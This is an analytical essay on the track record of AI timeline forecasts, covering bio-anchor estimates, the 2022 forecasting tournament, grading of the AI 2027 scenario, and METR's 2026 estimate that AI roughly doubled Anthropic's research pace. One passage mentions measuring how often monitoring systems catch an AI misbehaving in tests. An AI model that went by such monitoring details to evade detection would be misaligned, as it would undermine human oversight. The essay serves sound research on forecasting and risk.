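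Reweighting AI risk models is also harder. The IPCC could give the hot climate models less weight because it had evidence from outside the models. Someone who gives an AI model less weight merely because its date is unusual is relying on the other models, which may share an error. In the 1970s, the same approach would have discounted Lovins's energy forecast, which proved more accurate than most.

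Of the four fields, long-range energy forecasting is the closest to AI timelines. Energy use depends on technology, investment and policy, and the models extrapolated trends that had held for decades. The resemblance supports wider intervals but not later dates, because energy use fell short of the trend, whereas AI could just as well run ahead of it. Applying the fourfold factor mechanically to Lifland's or Halstead's final forecasts would be a mistake, because both had already widened their model's range by judgement. The factor is a better guide to how little to trust a model's unadjusted range.

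Forecasts can also change what they predict. A warning about an epidemic may keep people at home, and a forecast of an energy shortage may persuade a government to save energy. AI forecasts could likewise prompt a slowdown. Hausfather's method can partly address this problem if AI forecasters publish the growth in computing power and staff that they assume, so that others can later rerun the model with the real figures. But Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003) complain in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* that energy forecasters rarely look back at past work, which suggests that few people may rerun AI models.

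Models of AI catastrophe have more in common with reactor safety models, but AI has no equivalent of the 15,000 reactor-years of experience. Researchers could still measure some parts of these models, such as how often a monitoring system catches an AI that misbehaves in a test. Similarly, reactor engineers had good data on pumps and valves long before they had a good list of the ways a core could melt.

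## How structurally uncertain AI forecasts have fared

AI forecasts also have a short track record. Most of those that can be checked so far concern benchmark scores, revenue and computing power, because nobody has yet built an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Some forecasts failed because a number in the model was wrong, and others because the model's structure was wrong.

### Forecasts based on the brain

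In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about ten trillion operations a second to match the human brain. He expected supercomputers to reach this speed before 2010 and personal computers to reach it by 2030. Supercomputers passed it in the early 2000s, so his hardware forecast was good, if a little cautious. But no supercomputer of that era had anything like human intelligence. Anyone who took the hardware date as the date of human-level AI was wrong despite having an accurate input, because the structure of the calculation left out how the machine would acquire its abilities.

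Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, also reasoned from the brain's computing power. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and Legg in about 2028. Both dates are close to those from today's forecasting models, although they were chosen well before large language models existed. If human-level AI does arrive then, the date alone won't show that their reasoning was right, because errors can cancel, as they did in the accurate climate projection from 1970.

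Cotra's biological anchors report repaired part of this structure by using the computation needed to train a brain. In February 2026, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, reviewed the report and found that Cotra, and later Tom Davidson, had come close on how much companies would spend on computing and how much computation a dollar would buy. Together these amounted to a forecast of the data-centre boom. Both forecasters ignored the length of training runs, which probably seemed a reasonable simplification. Their serious mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

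Over five years, software efficiency grows 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200% a year. If computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, as in METR's simpler model, a milestone that needs a billion times today's effective compute is 17 years away with the slower software progress and 10 years away with the faster.

This was a parameter error, and new numbers alone brought the Full Takeoff Model's date forward by about a decade. But the bad number also had a structural cause. Cotra's estimate came mainly from one study, which measured how much less computation AI needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. Using that study meant assuming that software progress is a single quantity, much the same for every task. It is still unknown whether Cotra was right about the requirement itself, since nobody has reached the milestone.

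### Forecasters against 18 months of progress

The outcomes of some questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament are now known. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but the experts did better on AI. Four questions covered scores on three benchmarks and whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the gold medal, which AI achieved in 2025, the experts had given 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

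Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. But there were only four questions, and they are closer to one test than to four because rapid AI progress would likely make them all come out the same way.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reaches a similar ranking from more recent forecasts. Over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who expected what these leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done well.

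| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
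| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's own forecasts for the first two rows were higher than most people's. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given that a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

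Not every forecast erred in this direction. Todd's median forecast for frontier companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he now thinks may be too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by this point. So the record supports a claim about capabilities, mostly in mathematics and programming, but provides much less evidence about how quickly AI changes the economy.

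Todd attributes his underestimates of AI progress to two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old and new trends. He also misread the scale of benchmark scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Both mistakes were about the shape of the curve, and he had corrected them by the end of 2025. His later forecasts were more accurate.

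### A scenario with dates on it

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most forecasts because it makes many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each number with the actual figure and estimated that progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

That figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to group them by category, which gave results from 58% to 66%. When they counted each prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

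The components differed far more than the averages. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the speed in the model's central run, but at only 0.66 times the speed of the curve in the faulty chart. A reader who had relied on the chart would have concluded that AI was well behind schedule.

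Later data raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%. Revenue was by then ahead of the scenario. In the scenario, the largest AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but by Todd's figures Anthropic's was around $65 billion a year at that point.

Todd counts *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its timeline was also meant to be a little fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a later note that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Someone with those medians should have expected progress at less than 100% of the scenario's pace.

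However, the good match is weak evidence for the scenario's structure. The scenario's distinctive claim is that AI will speed up AI research, leading to runaway progress, and it places most of this in 2027. Any forecast that extrapolated the faster recent trend would have matched 2025 about as well.

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the pace as a separate forecasting method. At 65% of the scenario's speed, its 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After they allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. By August, a pace of 75% implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and 60% implied early 2028. Kokotajlo saw this method as agreeing with his time-horizon, coding-uplift and revenue anchors, and moved his final forecast a month earlier because of it.

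### August and November 2026

The August forecast left its makers "somewhat more confident", partly because the three anchors gave such similar dates. But their preferred anchor, coding uplift, was hard to measure. METR's first study, with data from early 2025, had found that AI slowed experienced developers by 20%. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the second study's figure was unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour and could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

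METR then tried to measure the whole research process instead of individual tasks. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

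The main public evidence of acceleration is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR put the ratio between these rates at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which is consistent with the 1.7-fold AI-driven speed-up that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's findings.

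Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, their August model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. Averaging the three forecasters' probabilities would also have given less than 4%, since an average can't exceed the highest number in it. The anchors shared an error that their agreement had hidden.

The estimate also moved AI's speed-up of software research from behind the *AI 2027* scenario to ahead of it. A 1.7-fold speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario, which was then 19 months old, so by this measure progress had run at about 126% of the scenario's pace. In August, this measure had been far behind the others, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025.

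Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, he and his co-authors all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately and substantially slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance of Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. They used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
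| Exponential extrapolation of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolation of how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the uplift gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, assuming a software-only explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

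These dates also agree fairly well, but that is no more reason to trust them than it was in August. Several of the methods use inputs from the same company, and METR's report was the largest single influence on the final forecasts. If Anthropic's staff overestimate their own speed-up, or METR misread the cause of the acceleration, more than one row is wrong.

For the last method, the modellers kept the equations and parameter ranges from August and discarded every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the modellers also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because runs that passed only the first filter typically had a larger speed-up.

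Filtering corrects a model's parameters but not its structure. If the August forecast failed because the model was missing an equation, the filter will keep the runs whose parameters happen to compensate for the omission, and those parameters may forecast badly later.

Lifland and his colleagues considered changing the model's numbers and changing its equations. One of the main possible sources of error they identified concerns coding by AI that is close to the Automated Coder milestone. They call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion about whether the numbers or the equations were wrong.

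### Who already knew

Other outsiders were surprised too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 alongside its model Claude Opus 5.5.

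Anthropic had private evidence even sooner. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

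Part of the surprise was therefore about the present. In August the AI Futures Project had to guess the current speed-up, while Anthropic had much better data on it. Better equations would not have supplied that data, but the range they produced was still too narrow given what their makers knew, since it gave the true value less than a 4% chance.

### How firm the twofold estimate is

METR described its estimate as highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers statistical error under METR's preferred analysis. Other reasonable choices, including different assumptions about how hard the test questions are, gave central estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A single team thus found the same kind of variation as the many-analyst experiments.

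When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

| Overall acceleration | AI-driven speed-up if AI causes 80% of the increase | If AI causes half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
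| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 1.95 |

An AI-driven speed-up of 1.4 would be near the top of the range Greenblatt had expected. Whether November was a shock or called for a modest revision depends as much on how the data are analyzed as on the data themselves.

The shape of the acceleration is also uncertain. A commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the scores also fit a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Based on public models alone, one could argue for the jump with no change in slope. The internal models are evidence against that, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration would lead to forecasts of slower progress than a lasting doubling of the pace.

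AECI relies mostly on tasks with clear goals and answers that a computer can check. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) questions how far the result applies to more complex work. Lorica still considers the central finding significant, and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and said it removed this evidence because it could help other developers. The removed evidence includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI and for ruling out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR adds that much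 of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The published conclusion still has some value, since METR saw the data and had the right to disclose when its findings depended on redacted material. But METR introduced the 80% figure with the words "We guess", and nobody outside METR and Anthropic can examine it the way titotal examined the *AI 2027* model. titotal found the bug in that model because the model was public.

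### What else could have caused the acceleration

If AI alone doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if compute stays on trend, doubling the pace of progress requires software to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to two to three times because the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. Improving software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and substitute with an elasticity of 1, labour has to grow by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as research goes faster, so Cotra's final estimate is about ten times.

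That is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. But the calculation depends on the disputed elasticity. At 0.7, the figure for American manufacturing, tripling the pace of software research would take about 26 times the labour instead of nine. So either labour replaces experiments fairly easily, the uplift is enormous, or something besides AI labour explains much of the acceleration.

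In Redwood Research's earlier *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considered the claim that AI makes staff four times as productive. Taken literally, the claim means that AI is as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. He thought this very unlikely at the time.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely accepted METR's findings and then changed his mind. He calculates that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, and this were worth having 49 times as many people, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's compute, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2.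 Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times for researchers and only 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress.

The survey is a better guide than a poll asking people to estimate speed-up multiples, because people find it easier to picture losing colleagues than working at 12 times their normal speed. However, it covers a different company and compares the newest AI with the older GPT-5.2, so it leaves out any speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

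He also points to computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out as an important cause. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experiment compute multiplies the pace of progress by 1.24, with no change in AI's uplift. If the effects multiply, AI and all other causes would need to contribute a factor of only about 1.5 to reach 1.9. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips, so some of the extra compute may be a result of AI. But a forecast still has to count compute separately, because AI that writes code faster doesn't increase the supply of chips.

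In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a discussion thread that has continued since, the writer nostalgebraist proposes a simpler cause that could explain the speedups at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to help from AI, since coding agents were too weak in 2024.

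This fits the lower ratio for all developers together and Epoch AI's finding that a line with one change of slope described several measures well. METR's account also allows for it at first, since METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. The accounts differ about 2026 and after, but one year of noisy scores isn't enough to tell which is right. Reinforcement learning alone would leave Anthropic on a steeper but straight line, while automated research should make the line keep bending upward.

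### Another company, another answer

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

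Tadepalli regards DeepMind's recovery as evidence against a decisive role for AI in research. Many people, including him, had stopped counting it as a frontier company, but it caught up, apparently without internal AI as strong as its rivals'. Outsiders can't compare the companies' internal models, which weakens his argument. DeepMind's own account has also shifted. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) quotes a late November interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains.

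The October report and METR's assessment can both be right, since companies use AI differently and measure their progress on different indexes. The AI Futures Model describes a leading company, so it can be right even if some other companies don't speed up. Still, DeepMind's steady index is a reason not to read 1.9 as the pace of the whole industry. Neither company's figures are easy to check, because most of the best evidence behind one assessment is undisclosed and the other is a company's report about itself.

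### How far one surprise should move a forecaster

A forecaster who makes 20 independent predictions, each with a 4% chance of missing in this way, has a 56% chance of at least one such miss. But the whole takeoff forecast depends on the pace of AI-driven research, so this miss matters more than a wrong guess about, say, OpenAI's valuation.

The size of the update depends on what other models predicted and how much the forecaster trusts the measurement. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to the August model and to a rival that put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up at 20%. If the speed-up is certain to have happened, the August model's weight falls from 50% to 17%. If METR's evidence makes the speed-up only 50% likely to have happened, the weight falls to 36%. The 36% figure is closer to what the public evidence supports, given the range from 1.1 to 2.9.

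Giving the August model less weight doesn't show which part of it is wrong. The filtered runs demonstrate that its equations can produce the new result with different parameters, and equations with a different link between coding and research could produce it too. The surprise also doesn't favour every model with an early date. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence is about the automation of AI research, while many people with long timelines expect the delay to come afterwards, when AI has to learn work that companies can't easily collect data on. The step from SAR to TED-AI is as uncertain as it was in August.

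The new dates also lie inside the old intervals. In August, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027. So the model's range for the current pace was probably too narrow, but its much wider range of dates hasn't been shown wrong. The first of the new dates to arrive will be February 2027, the filtered model's median for SAR.
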